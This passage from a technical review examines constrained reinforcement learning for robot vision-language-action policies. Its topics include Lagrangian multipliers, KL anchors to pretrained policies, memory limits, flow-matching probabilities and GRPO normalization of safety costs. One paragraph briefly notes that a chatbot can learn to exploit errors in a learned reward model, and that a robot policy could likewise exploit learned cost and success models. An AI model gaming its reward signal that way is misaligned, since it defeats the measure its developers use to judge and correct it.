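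Tetteh and Fleming first took these results as evidence of a basic weakness in methods that respond only after a collision. They dropped that conclusion in a reanalysis three months later, *Vision—Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026). When they tested policies from six of the training methods on the harder level, none completed the first of the track's seven stages. Across those methods, average cost rose almost in proportion to the distance travelled, although two methods with high costs accounted for much of this pattern. A low cost could therefore mean that the car barely moved, and Tetteh and Fleming no longer use the costs to rank the methods by safety.

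The reanalysis also included Lagrangian PPO with different settings, and its cost near the end of training on the harder level was 20.9, compared with 55.8 in the table. The new runs made 40 passes over each batch instead of 10 and started the multiplier at 0.001 instead of 0. The cause of the improvement is uncertain because there were only two new runs, with different random seeds. Still, the change was larger than the gap between Lagrangian PPO and CPO in the original test.

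The training schedule also favoured CPO. One million steps in batches of 20,000 allow only 50 multiplier updates, compared with about 3,660 in SafeVLA. At roughly 0.035 per update under Adam, a learned multiplier could rise to only about 1.75 by the end of training, while CPO can set a high multiplier immediately. Lagrangian PPO still met the budget under the same schedule with its new settings, so a developer with a VLA has good reason to try similar changes before switching to CPO, whose updates take more computation.

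## How does staying close to the pretrained policy affect the constraint?

Many fine-tuning methods penalize a policy for moving away from the pretrained one, because training could destroy skills it already has. If the pretrained policy is unsafe, this penalty works against the safety constraint. The multiplier then has to rise further to meet the same budget, and a strict limit on the distance between the two policies can make the budget impossible to meet. The penalty still steadies training and may protect existing skills. SafeVLA apparently did not use one.

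### Trust regions, anchors and implicit restraint

A trust region moves with the policy, so many small steps can add up to a large change. If every batch cut the probability of a risky action by 10%, the edge of SafeVLA's clip range, that probability would fall from 90% to below 10% in 21 batches. The whole run has about 3,660 batches.

A KL anchor pulls the policy back toward the pretrained policy, and the strength of the pull depends on how far the policy has moved in total, however small each update was. In *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching*, Dong, Lee and colleagues (2026) call their limit on divergence from the pretrained policy a trust region, but it is an anchor in the sense used here. *SafeDojo* includes a KL anchor in its loss but sets the anchor's weight to zero and relies on clipping, which doesn't keep the policy near its starting point.

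Small learning rates, frozen encoders, adapters and short training runs also restrain how much a policy changes, but they don't pull it back toward the pretrained policy. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) trains OpenVLA through rank-32 adapters on all its linear layers. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, such an adapter has 1.6% as many parameters as the matrix. The adapters restrict the directions in which the network can change, but not how far it can move in those directions.

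### The best policy under an anchor

Take a single decision in a single situation. Let π₀ be the pretrained policy, A_r and A_c the reward and cost advantages, λ the multiplier and β the weight of the anchor. Training maximizes

Σ π(a) [A_r(a) − λA_c(a)] − β Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π₀(a))

over all policies π whose probabilities add up to 1. At the maximum, the derivative must be the same for every action, because otherwise shifting probability from one action to another would improve the total. If ν is that common value, then

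A_r(a) − λA_c(a) − β log(π(a)/π₀(a)) − β = ν

Solving for π(a) gives

π(a) = π₀(a) exp((A_r(a) − λA_c(a))/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The anchored policy therefore starts from the pretrained probabilities and reweights them. With a small β, the action with the highest penalized advantage takes over, and with a large β little changes. An action that the pretrained policy never takes keeps a probability of zero, so an anchored robot can't discover a safe manoeuvre that its pretrained policy would never try.

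Dong and colleagues use the same formula without a cost term. In a task with many decisions, the advantages must also include the anchor penalties the robot will incur later, but the solution keeps the same form.

### How an unsafe starting point raises the multiplier

Suppose a pretrained policy takes a risky action 90% of the time. The action earns 0.2 more reward than the safe alternative and has a cost of 1, and the budget is 0.1, so the robot may take the risk in only 10% of episodes. The odds of the risky action must fall from 9 to 1/9, a factor of 81. The formula multiplies the odds by exp((0.2 − λ)/β), so the multiplier has to be

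λ = 0.2 + β ln 81 ≈ 0.2 + 4.39β

The 0.2 cancels the extra reward and would be needed even without an anchor. The rest overcomes the pretrained policy's existing behavior. The table also includes a policy that almost never takes the safe action, perhaps because its demonstrators rarely did, and one that is already within the budget.

| Anchor weight β | Multiplier if pretrained policy is 90% risky | 99.9% risky | 5% risky |
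|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 1.11 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 4.59 | 9.30 | 0 |

A higher multiplier takes longer to reach. At SafeVLA's multiplier learning rate of 0.035, the published update rule adds at most 0.028 per batch in the 90% case. The multiplier therefore takes at least 23 batches to reach 0.64 and at least 164 to reach 4.59, and the robot exceeds its budget throughout.

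With the 5% policy, the anchor helps satisfy the constraint. At β = 1, the anchor alone keeps the risky action at about 6%, so the multiplier can stay at zero.

The anchor also affects which accidents remain. An episode might contain two risky decisions, each with the same reward and cost as before, where the pretrained policy takes the first risk 90% of the time and the second 10%. Without an anchor, every split of a total budget of 0.1 earns the same return. With an anchor, the best policy takes the first risk 9.9% of the time and the second 0.1%, so nearly all the remaining accidents come from the risk the pretrained policy took most often. This is a bad split if the first risk is touching a stove and the second is brushing a door frame.

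### When the budget becomes unreachable

Some methods replace the penalty with a hard limit on the KL divergence. Moving the risky action from 90% to 10% takes a divergence of 1.76. If the limit is 0.5, the safest policy it allows still takes the risky action about 50% of the time, five times the budget. Because the cost can't fall to the budget, the multiplier keeps growing. At SafeVLA's learning rate, it would grow by about 0.014 per batch and end the run near 52, where reward has only 2% of the weight, so the robot would do its task worse while still exceeding the budget.

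A KL limit can exclude every policy that stays under the budget, in which case the zero-duality-gap theorem no longer applies. A developer can recognize this when the multiplier keeps climbing while the cost stays flat above the budget. Adjusting the multiplier's learning rate won't help. The only remedies are a looser KL limit, a higher budget or a safer reference policy.

How tight a divergence limit is depends on whether it applies per episode or per step. If the risky choice comes up once in a 100-step episode and the policy changes nowhere else, a divergence of 1.76 per episode is 0.018 per step. In SafeVLA's object-search task, the pretrained policy's average cost was about 13.5 and the budget was 2.32. If collisions are independent and rare at any one step, reducing the average cost to the budget takes a divergence of at least 7.1 per episode, or about 0.014 per step over 500 steps.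 These figures are minimums because learning the task better also changes the policy.

Dong and colleagues treat the anchor's weight as a multiplier too, raising it when the divergence exceeds a chosen limit and lowering it otherwise. Their policies have no safety budget, but a designer could combine the two rules. In the example with a KL limit of 0.5, the cost multiplier would push the policy away from its starting point while the KL multiplier pulled it back, and both multipliers would grow forever. If both have the same learning rate, the policy settles at taking the risk 44% of the time with a divergence of 0.64, which violates both limits.

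Even a fixed penalty can make the budget unreachable if the loss divides reward and cost by 1 + λ, as SafeVLA's does. Suppose a developer adds an anchor outside that division:

(−R + λK)/(1 + λ) + β × KL

The weight on cost, λ/(1 + λ), never exceeds 1, but the anchor keeps its full weight β. This is equivalent to an undivided loss with an anchor weight of β(1 + λ), so the anchor strengthens whenever the multiplier rises. At β = 0.1, the multiplier in the 90% example must reach 1.14 instead of 0.64. Above β = 0.23, no multiplier is high enough to meet the constraint. At β = 1, the robot would still take the risk 77% of the time, however large the multiplier became. Dividing the anchor term by 1 + λ as well solves the problem.

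*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) calls for the same caution. Its method scales the weights on reward and costs to add up to 1, so the weight on cost is again at most 1, and the GRPO objective it starts from has a separate KL anchor. The cutoff for β would differ because the method standardizes rewards and costs.

### What the anchor gives in return

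Without an anchor, the multiplier in the 90% example would have to be exactly 0.2, and at that value every mixture of the risky and safe actions is equally good. With a KL anchor of β = 0.1, a multiplier of 0.64 makes the 10% mixture the single best policy. A slightly different multiplier changes the mixture only slightly, so the policy no longer flips suddenly between hurrying and caution. The curvature of the KL term also damps the oscillation seen in the two-policy example.

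An anchor also limits the harm from wrong advantage estimates. Suppose the cost value function underestimates the cost of the risky action by 0.1, and the multiplier is at the value that would give a 10% risk with correct estimates.

| Anchor weight β | Multiplier | Actual share of risky actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.24 | 56% |
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 17% |
| 1 | 4.59 | 15% |

The formula divides the penalized advantage by β, so weak regularization toward the pretrained policy (a small β) magnifies the error. The multiplier would eventually rise with the extra collisions, but one multiplier can't correct both an underestimate near stoves and an overestimate in hallways.

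Dong and colleagues prove a general version of this, in which the bound on the policy's change grows exponentially with the error divided by β. On a simulated task with a can, two methods with a fixed anchor strength fell from over 80% success to near zero, while Dong and colleagues' adjustable anchor stayed stable. Across 50 other simulated tasks, their method succeeded 68% of the time when trained only on recorded data, compared with 46% for the best alternative. These were flow policies, which turn random noise into an action over several steps, and they learned from stored data. The results support controlling the distance from the pretrained policy, but the experiments had no safety cost, so they can't show what happens when a safety multiplier pushes the policy away from it.

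They also warn that an ordinary KL penalty in the loss can let the divergence far exceed its target when the learned value function strongly favors different actions. A large safety multiplier could presumably have the same effect.

### Does an anchor preserve skills?

The usual anchor measures the divergence of the new policy from the pretrained one, and this direction penalizes forgetting only lightly. If the new policy drops a behaviour that the pretrained policy uses with probability q, keeping everything else in proportion, the divergence is −ln(1 − q). This is only 0.05 for a behaviour that the robot used 5% of the time, but 2.30 for one that it used 90% of the time. The anchor therefore protects common habits, including unsafe ones, much better than rare skills, such as backing out of a tight corner.

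*ARMOR* (2026), a study of language models, measured the divergence between the new policy and the reference in both directions. Raising the anchor weight sharply reduced the divergence of the new policy from the reference. It was much less effective at reducing the divergence of the reference from the new policy, which is large when the new policy has lost some of the reference's behaviours. Very strong anchors also suppressed the exploration that learning requires.

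Robot policies can forget severely when the only restraints are small or clipped updates. In *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning*, Yardımcı and Çoğurcu (2026) trained a 450-million-parameter VLA on seven simulated tasks at once. They counted a task as collapsed when its success rate fell below half its starting value. PPO clipped every update, and the recipe lists no KL anchor. Tasks collapsed in two of three runs with fixed exploration noise and in all three with learned noise. No task collapsed when a controller adjusted the noise using the novelty of the situation and the value estimates, but average success in those runs still fell from 65% to 56–59%.

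Number rounding may have been a hidden limit on how far the policy drifted in that experiment. The training software stored weights in a 16-bit format that rounds away very small changes, and 96% of the weights in the action-producing part of the network stayed identical over three consecutive iterations. When Yardımcı and Çoğurcu kept a more precise copy of the weights at the same learning rate, all seven tasks collapsed with fixed noise and three collapsed with the controller. These were single runs, and a lower learning rate might have avoided the collapses. Still, a developer who changes the number format may also change how far the policy drifts.

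A collapsed task is especially hard to recover under a safety constraint. Once every attempt fails, the success reward no longer favours any action. The attempts can still differ in cost, so the cost term continues to train the robot to avoid collisions, which it can easily do by standing still. GRPO has this problem whenever every attempt in a group fails, if it standardizes reward and cost separately as Girgis and colleagues do. An anchor would still pull the robot towards its old behaviour. This is probably the best argument for using a weak anchor with a VLA that must remain able to do many tasks.

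Fine-tuning without an anchor to the pretrained policy doesn't always cause forgetting, though. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) fine-tuned VLAs by reinforcement learning on 30 tasks in sequence, and performance stayed robust even though the printed objective has no KL term. The combination of a large pretrained network and small adapters seems to explain part of this.

Freezing parts of the network is a less reliable way to stay close to the pretrained policy. In *Scaling Sim-to-Real VLA Reinforcement Learning with Generative 3D Worlds* (2026), freezing the vision-language part lowered the best success rate reached in training. In long runs, success often peaked and then declined towards zero.

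### What existing systems do

In *FLaRe*, Hu, Hendrix and colleagues (2024) restrained the policy implicitly. They cut the learning rate to a tenth of the rate used for training from scratch, gave the value function its own network, and removed PPO's entropy bonus, which rewards random behaviour. An entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL anchor to a policy that picks every action equally often, so it pulls the robot away from its pretrained skills. When they undid any one of these choices, success on the fetching task fell to zero.

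Hu and colleagues used these restraints, reported no anchor, and added a fixed penalty of 0.5 per collision. Collisions fell from 10.0 to 3.1 per episode, while success barely changed, from 66.9% to 66.7%. A policy can therefore become much safer without an anchor and keep the skill it is being trained on. They fine-tuned for each task separately, so the result doesn't show whether the robot kept its other skills.

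Zhang and colleagues used the same learning rate for SafeVLA and set the entropy bonus to zero. They say they drew on Safe RLHF, in which Dai and colleagues used a KL anchor, but SafeVLA's printed loss and list of settings don't include one. The published example training command has no anchor weight either, though the loss code could still contain an anchor.

Systems that train only for task success also often omit the anchor to the pretrained policy. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) sets the anchor's weight to zero when training OpenVLA-OFT, but stops after at most 50 training steps in its world model, which limits drift. The GRPO objective in *RLinf-VLA* (2025) has no KL term.

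Chatbots may need to stay close to their starting policy more than simulated robots do. A language model can learn to exploit errors in a learned reward model, and staying close to the starting policy keeps it near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. This argument applies more strongly to SafeDojo than to SafeVLA. SafeVLA has no learned reward or cost model to exploit, whereas SafeDojo learns its success score, collision predictor and world model, so its policy could exploit errors in all three.

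### Anchoring to safe demonstrations

A developer can keep the benefits of an anchor and reduce its conflict with the budget by choosing a safer reference policy, such as the pretrained policy after fine-tuning on collision-free demonstrations. *SafeDojo* starts all its policies from such a model, but it sets the anchor weight to zero, so it doesn't test this idea.

Safe demonstrations don't guarantee a safe reference policy. The demonstrator may never have come close to an obstacle, and in *LIBERO-Safety*, training on demonstrations without obstacles left collision rates high. In situations outside the data, staying close to the reference policy pulls the robot towards whatever that policy happens to do. Measuring the reference policy's constraint cost before fine-tuning would show how far the multiplier's penalty has to reduce it.

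Another option is to anchor the policy to demonstrations. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained policies in simulation and added an imitation loss on real demonstrations to limit forgetting. OpenVLA's average success on four real tasks was 64%, compared with 40% after imitation on real and simulated data. For a second VLA, the figures were 66% and 46%. *Scaling by Diversified Experience for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead retrieves demonstrations that resemble the robot's current situation and trains the policy to imitate them alongside its own attempts.

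An imitation loss heavily penalizes the policy for giving up a demonstrated action, so it protects rare skills better than the usual KL anchor, but it also makes unsafe demonstrations more harmful. If demonstrators took the risky action 90% of the time, the multiplier in the example would have to reach 0.2 + 8.89β, about twice the increase that the KL anchor causes. If they took it 5% of the time, the multiplier would need to reach only 0.2 − 0.56β. Removing demonstrations with collisions therefore matters more with an imitation loss.

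Zhang and colleagues tested SafeVLA with budgets of 10%, 20% and 50% of FLaRe's cost, and listed no anchor. Shi and colleagues varied the weight of their imitation loss, but had no safety budget. None of these experiments varied both the budget and the anchor weight, so the account of how they interact rests on theory. If the theory is right, the final multiplier should rise roughly in proportion to the anchor weight, and more steeply the less safe the reference policy is. A developer could check this by training with several anchor weights at one budget.

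## What has to change for policies with billions of parameters?

The Lagrangian works the same way for a network of any size, but PPO is harder to run on a large one. It trains two value functions alongside the policy, which takes extra memory. It also needs enough batches for the multiplier to settle, and it needs the probability of each action. Sharing one network between the value functions solves most of the memory problem. Workarounds exist for policies that don't provide action probabilities, but their developers have tested them only on task reward. GRPO needs no value functions, but it can give distorted signals about rare accidents.

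### Fitting the value functions into memory

*Unlocking the Critic* (2026), a study of language models, counts 16 bytes of memory for each parameter trained with Adam and 2 bytes for each frozen one. A 7-billion-parameter policy therefore takes 112 GB to train. Separate reward and cost value functions of the same size bring the total to 336 GB, which is more than four 80 GB GPUs can hold. With a 4-billion-parameter model, a training step also took longer when the value function was trained (582 seconds) than when it was frozen (421 seconds).

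The reward and constraint value functions can share a network. Girgis and colleagues built a Lagrangian PPO baseline with one extra 3-billion-parameter network, trained through adapters, and added a small linear output for each reward and constraint. If the network produces 4,096 features, each output needs only 4,097 parameters. *OVOGO* (2026) uses a smaller value model, with about 7.8 million trainable parameters on top of frozen image and language encoders.

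*π_RL* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attaches the value function to the policy's own network. It fine-tunes π0 and π0.5, two VLAs from the company Physical Intelligence. Each has about 3.3 billion parameters, but *π_RL* trains only the 300 million that generate actions. By the same accounting, this takes about 11 GB of memory, compared with 53 GB for training every parameter.

Sharing a network between the policy and value function is risky. When FLaRe did this, its success rate fell to zero. In π0.5, the value function takes the output of the frozen vision-language part as input, so training it can't disturb the policy. But freezing that part may leave safety problems in place. For example, if the pretrained network barely detects a drinking glass, training only the action generator may not fix that. Chen and colleagues suspect that freezing also limited their gains on unfamiliar textures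 and backgrounds.

A new value function also guides the policy poorly at first. In one benchmark, success dipped early in training and recovered once the value estimates improved. Girgis and colleagues avoid this by training the value network for 200 steps before they update the policy. A cost value function probably needs the same head start, because early errors could make dangerous actions look safe.

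### Fewer and larger batches

The simulator can be slower than the policy. OpenVLA-OFT outputs a chunk, a short sequence of actions that the simulator executes one by one. According to *RLinf-VLA*, this changes the ratio of generation to execution from 1:1 to about 1:15. The simulator then becomes the main bottleneck on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks whose physics runs on CPUs.

Training runs on large VLAs can also have few updates. For one group of LIBERO tasks, Chen and colleagues collected 500 batches. For each batch, they ran 64 environments eight times, with up to 240 steps per run. Each batch therefore had up to 122,880 steps, 30 times as many as SafeVLA's. On another benchmark, most tasks took only 40 batches.

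Their runs had no multiplier, but training with a safety constraint would normally include one and update it once per batch. With Adam and SafeVLA's learning rate of 0.035, the multiplier could rise by only about 1.4 in 40 updates. Its starting value therefore matters much more than it does over SafeVLA's 3,660 updates. *SafeDojo*, with only 20–100 policy updates, was sensitive to the starting value.

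Large batches partly make up for this because they give a more accurate estimate of the cost. At SafeVLA's budget, the typical error in that estimate would fall from about 0.5 with eight episodes to about 0.07 with 512. A higher multiplier learning rate or a proportional term would then add much less noise. CPO would also benefit from the better estimates, but its updates would still require a lot of computation.

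### Action probabilities for tokens and chunks

For a VLA that outputs actions as discrete tokens, the probabilities in PPO's ratio are easy to compute. The network gives every possible token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. If seven tokens describe an arm movement, the log-probability of the movement is the sum of seven log-probabilities:

log π(a | o) = Σⱼ log p(tokenⱼ | o, earlier tokens)

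Some versions of OpenVLA-OFT predict all tokens in parallel, so each token's probability depends only on the observation, but the action's log-probability is still the sum of the token log-probabilities. Other policies output a mean and a variance for each number in the action, and the formula for the normal distribution gives the log-probability.

The ratio is more sensitive to small updates when it is computed over a chunk. A chunk of eight movements has 56 tokens. If an update makes every token 1% more likely, the ratio is 1.07 for one movement but 1.75 for the whole chunk. SafeVLA's clip at 1.1 would not affect the single movement but would stop the update from making the chunk even more likely, so a clip range that suits single movements may be too tight for chunks.

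Chunking also makes it harder to tell which action caused an accident. Chen and colleagues treat a chunk as one decision and add up its rewards. If they did the same with costs, a collision on the third of ten actions would count equally against all ten, including those that came after it. *RLinf-VLA* reports that estimating a value for each action consistently works better for OpenVLA-OFT than estimating one per chunk.

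Long chunks also hurt task learning. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, π0 initially succeeded 72.6% of the time with chunks of 20 actions and 70.5% with chunks of 10. After 100 training steps, its success rate was 89.2% with the longer chunks and 95.5% with the shorter ones. Long chunks are a safety problem too, because the robot doesn't look again until it has finished the chunk.

### Why flow matching makes probabilities hard to compute

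π0 generates actions by flow matching. It starts from random numbers A⁰ and moves them towards a useful action in several small steps:

A^(τ+δ) = A^τ + δ v(A^τ, o)

Here τ runs from 0 to 1, δ is the step size, and the network v gives the direction of movement. After the last step, A¹ is the chunk of actions.

The starting numbers have a known probability density, but the steps stretch and squeeze it. If they squeeze a range of starting values into half its width, the density there doubles. In the limit of very small steps, the density of the final chunk is

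log p(A¹) = log p(A⁰) − ∫₀¹ tr(∂v/∂A) dτ

The trace measures how fast the flow stretches or squeezes at each moment. π0 predicts 50 actions at a time, so with seven numbers per action, an exact trace needs 350 derivative calculations at every step. PPO would then have to differentiate the result. Random sampling can estimate the trace with less computation, but Chen and colleagues consider direct likelihood calculations inaccurate when the policy uses only a few steps.

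### Two ways around the missing probability

Chen and colleagues avoid the integral by adding noise to the steps. In their first method, Flow-Noise, each step draws its result from a normal distribution around the usual next point, and a small network learns how much noise to add. The log-probability of the whole path is then a sum of simple terms, and PPO uses it in place of the log-probability of the final action. This is valid because making successful paths more likely also raises the expected reward.

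The second method, Flow-SDE, adds noise and corrects the direction of movement so that, in theory, the distribution of actions stays the same. The fast version adds noise to only one randomly chosen step per chunk, so PPO needs the probability of just that step. This made training about twice as fast as adding noise to every step.

When the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the gradient with respect to the mean is typically about 1/σ, so cutting σ to a quarter makes gradients roughly four times as large. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that training was unstable at their lowest noise level.

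On LIBERO, Flow-SDE raised π0's average success rate from 57.6% to 96.1%, and Flow-Noise raised it to 97.6%. The initial policies had learned from only a few demonstrations, so they had plenty of room to improve.

Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Flow-Matching Policies for Vision-Language-Action Models*, propose Flow Policy Optimization (FPO), which replaces the probability ratio with a substitute. They keep π0 frozen and train a separate flow model to steer it. For each sample, they measure how much an update lowers the flow-matching loss, which is the error the model was originally trained to reduce. They standardize this improvement across the batch to get z, and use

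ρ = exp(βz)

as the ratio, where β is a setting. They assume that a lower loss means a higher probability, which they describe as a mild assumption.

However, standardizing removes the size of the change. If an update changed every loss ten times as much, the ratios would stay the same. The clip can therefore identify which samples changed most, but can't detect whether the whole policy has moved too far. This is a drawback for safety training, where a high multiplier can cause large policy updates.

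FPO reached 87.2% on LIBERO. Chen and colleagues list 94.2% for π0 after imitation on the full demonstration set, so the result doesn't show that FPO works better than training on more demonstrations.

Neither paper includes a safety cost. Adding one to FPO would require both a value function for cost and a change in how estimates are chosen. Lyu and colleagues train several value functions and use the lowest estimate, which is cautious for reward. For cost, the lowest estimate would understate the danger, so the cautious choice is the highest.

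Chen and colleagues' methods add noise during training that is absent from the finished robot. At a high noise level, π0 succeeded in 46.6% of attempts before reinforcement learning, compared with 65.2% without noise. If noise also causes collisions, the multiplier would respond to accidents that the finished robot wouldn't have. Measuring the cost in separate noise-free episodes would avoid this but require more simulation.

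*Constrained Flow Policy Updates* (2026) combines a flow policy with a learned multiplier. Its constraint lowers the probability of actions whose estimated cost exceeds a threshold and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. Its experiments cover online safe reinforcement learning, but applying the method to π0 would add the problem of scale.

Other methods restrict the actions directly. *ActSafeGuard* (2026) scales each flow step to keep the action within fixed limits, and *CS-Pi* (2026) searches for actions that satisfy a constraint supplied at deployment and are still likely under the policy. These methods suit rules that a program can check for each action, such as a speed limit. A budget on average collisions is harder to check this way, because whether an action causes a collision may depend on what happens later.

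### Replacing the value functions with a group

GRPO computes a trajectory's advantage by subtracting the average return of a group of trajectories with the same starting point from the trajectory's own return, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's returns. This removes the need to train value functions, which reduces the memory needed for a 7-billion-parameter policy from 336 GB to 112 GB.

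But GRPO gives every action in a trajectory the same advantage. If a robot crosses a room safely, then makes a bad turn and hits a door frame, GRPO discourages the safe steps as much as the turn, whereas a value function can single out the turn. Chen and colleagues compared GRPO with PPO, which uses a value function, on π0.5. Average success was 97.9% with PPO and 91.5% with GRPO. The gap was widest on long tasks, where PPO reached 93.0% and GRPO 77.6%.

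GRPO-style training can still do better when the cost arrives only at the end. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed, 2026) trained a controller for a hybrid vehicle that had to finish a 3,605-step trip with its battery near a target level. The method averaged a feasibility rate of 75.4%, compared with 27.4% for Lagrangian PPO. The method also ranks trajectories by how well they meet the constraint, so the gain doesn't come only from removing the value function.

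### Why reward and cost need separate normalization

The obvious way to add a constraint to GRPO is to combine reward and costs first and then standardize the result. With two costs, the combined score of a trajectory is

S = R − λ₁C₁ − λ₂C₂

Let Z stand for a standardized signal, so that R minus its group average equals σ_R Z_R, and likewise for the costs. The advantage is then

A = (σ_R Z_R − λ₁σ₁Z₁ − λ₂σ₂Z₂) / σ_S

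If the three signals are uncorrelated, the standard deviation of the combined score is

σ_S = √(σ_R² + λ₁²σ₁² + λ₂²σ₂²)

The first multiplier λ₁ appears in σ_S, which divides every term, so raising λ₁ also weakens the reward and the second cost. Girgis and colleagues prove a general version that allows for correlated signals.

Their solution is to standardize each signal first and combine them afterwards:

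A = Z_R − λ₁Z₁ − λ₂Z₂

λ₁ now affects only its own term. The table shows how the weights on the standardized signals change when λ₁ rises from 1 to 4, with λ₂ = 1 and standard deviations of 0.5 for the reward, 0.5 for the first cost and 0.25 for the second.

| Signal | Combined first, λ₁ = 1 | Combined first, λ₁ = 4 | Separate, λ₁ = 1 | Separate, λ₁ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.67 | 0.24 | 1 | 1 |
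| First cost | 0.67 | 0.96 | 1 | 4 |
| Second cost | 0.33 | 0.12 | 1 | 1 |

When the signals are combined first, quadrupling the multiplier raises the first cost's weight by only 44% and cuts the weights of the reward and the second cost by 64% each, so the balance between those two doesn't change within this group. Other groups have different standard deviations, so the same multiplier has a different effect in each.

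The problem is worst when every trajectory in a group earns the same reward. With a single cost, the advantage is then −Z_C for any positive multiplier, so a multiplier of 0.001 has the same effect as one of 10.

Girgis and colleagues' weights add up to 1, so raising one multiplier still lowers the other weights, but by the same factor in every group.

A drawback of separate normalization is that a group in which one trajectory has a single collision and the rest have none gets the same cost advantages as a group in which one trajectory has ten. The multiplier is therefore no longer a fixed penalty per collision. The budget is still in the original cost units because the multiplier update uses the unstandardized cost.

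### The gridworld, driving and mathematics experiments

Girgis and colleagues first tested the two versions on a 10 × 10 grid. An agent had to reach a goal while avoiding lava, which covered 20% of the squares, and keeping its battery above 10%. The limit was 1% for each kind of violation, and training lasted 512,000 episodes.

Combining the signals before normalizing them drove both violation rates almost to zero early in training, even though the multipliers were small. The agent gave up performance by staying further below the limits than the designer required. Normalizing the signals separately let the rates rise towards their limits and gave more consistent results across five runs. In another test with fixed weights, a weight of only 0.01 on lava nearly eliminated lava visits when the signals were combined first, as the formula predicts for groups with little variation in reward.

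The driving experiment used a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model that writes a four-second path as text. It set a 1% limit on each of three violations: at-fault collisions, leaving the drivable area and driving in the wrong direction. The violation rates in the table come from real scenes. The overall score ranges from 0 to 1 and also covers progress and comfort. The last column gives this score for synthetic scenes in which the car has to recover from a bad position.

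| Method | At-fault collisions | Left drivable area | Score, real scenes | Score, synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.7% | 21.1% | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| Lagrangian PPO | 1.4% | 10.9% | 0.737 | 0.536 |
| GRPO, combined first | 4.5% | 11.3% | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| GRPO, separate | 4.3% | 7.2% | 0.774 | 0.516 |

Normalizing separately did better than combining first on all four measures. But it hardly reduced collisions, while Lagrangian PPO cut them by more than two-thirds. PPO also made less progress along the route, so part of its safety may come from slower driving. None of the methods kept all the violation rates within 1% on these test scenes.

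In the third experiment, language models solved school mathematics problems. The reward favoured short answers, and the constraints required correct answers in a valid format.

| Model size | Required accuracy | Lagrangian PPO | GRPO, combined first | GRPO, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 75% | 60.4% | 64.0% | 71.2% |
| 3 billion | 90% | 64.2% | 75.1% | 80.2% |
| 7 billion | 95% | 89.1% | 73.1% | 88.7% |

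Normalizing separately was again more accurate than combining before normalizing. On the largest model, it did about as well as PPO without using a value function. Every method met its accuracy target on the training problems but missed it on the test problems, sometimes by more than ten percentage points.

These results support separate normalization, but they provide little evidence about long robot tasks. The driving model outputs a whole path at once, so GRPO's inability to identify which action was bad matters less there than in a 500-step episode.

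### What happens to rare accidents

Suppose each trajectory has a cost of 1 if it contains a violation and 0 otherwise. If k of the G trajectories in a group violate the constraint, the standardized cost is √((G − k)/k) for those trajectories and −√(k/(G − k)) for the others. For a group of 16, this gives:

| Trajectories with a violation | Standardized cost with a violation | Standardized cost without |
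|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 1 | −1 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

A lone violation therefore counts almost four times as much as one in an evenly split group. This larger penalty applies to every action in the trajectory, even though the violation may have been bad luck. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) derives the same factor for language models, where training strongly reinforces a rare correct answer even if the model guessed it.

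If no rollout in a group violates the constraint, the cost from that group has no effect on the policy. With a violation rate of 1%, about 85% of groups would have no violations, so the policy would get a strong safety signal occasionally and none the rest of the time.

If every trajectory violates the constraint, the cost again has no effect on the policy, but the multiplier keeps rising because the average cost is over budget. This is a particularly bad form of windup, since the growing multiplier can't change the behaviour that makes it grow. With SafeVLA's learning rate, a budget of 0.1 and no other groups in the batch, the multiplier would gain about 3.15 in 100 updates. The first trajectory to avoid a violation would then get a cost contribution of about 12, compared with typical reward advantages of about 1.

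A batch with several starting points can fail in a way that is harder to notice. Suppose the robot always collides from two of ten starting points, and collides in one of 16 trajectories from each of the other eight. The average cost is 0.25, but the safety penalty provides a training signal only from those eight. Even if the robot stopped colliding from all eight, the average would still be 0.2, twice the budget. The multiplier would keep rising unless what the robot learned from the easier starts also reduced collisions from the two hard ones.

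These effects follow from the formula, and none of the constrained GRPO experiments described above measures them. They could be one reason GRPO hardly reduced collisions in the driving test. At a collision rate of 4.3%, about half of the groups of 16 would contain no collision.

Counting collisions, instead of only recording whether one happened, makes it less likely that all trajectories have the same cost. But standardization magnifies trivial differences, so predicted costs that range only from 0.010 to 0.012 could produce a full-strength signal. Rownak and colleagues prevent this by setting a minimum for the standard deviation.

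Among GRPO variants, Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, and DAPO skips groups in which all outcomes are the same (*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, 2026). Leaving out the division would stop the extra amplification of rare accidents. Skipping groups is riskier with a constraint, because if the skipped groups were also left out of the multiplier update, the measured cost would exclude the starting points where the robot always collides.

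A learned value function doesn't automatically solve the hardest case either, where the robot always collides from some starting point. An accurate value function predicts the collision, but none of the actions the robot tries looks better than the rest. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) trains a safety model that takes the camera image and the action as input. The model learns from stored experience, so training can reuse rare accidents many times. Training can then adjust the policy's action in the direction the model predicts is safer, even if the robot has never tried the resulting action. This again requires memory for an extra model, and it works only if the model's predictions hold for untried actions.

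## What did the SafeVLA experiments show?

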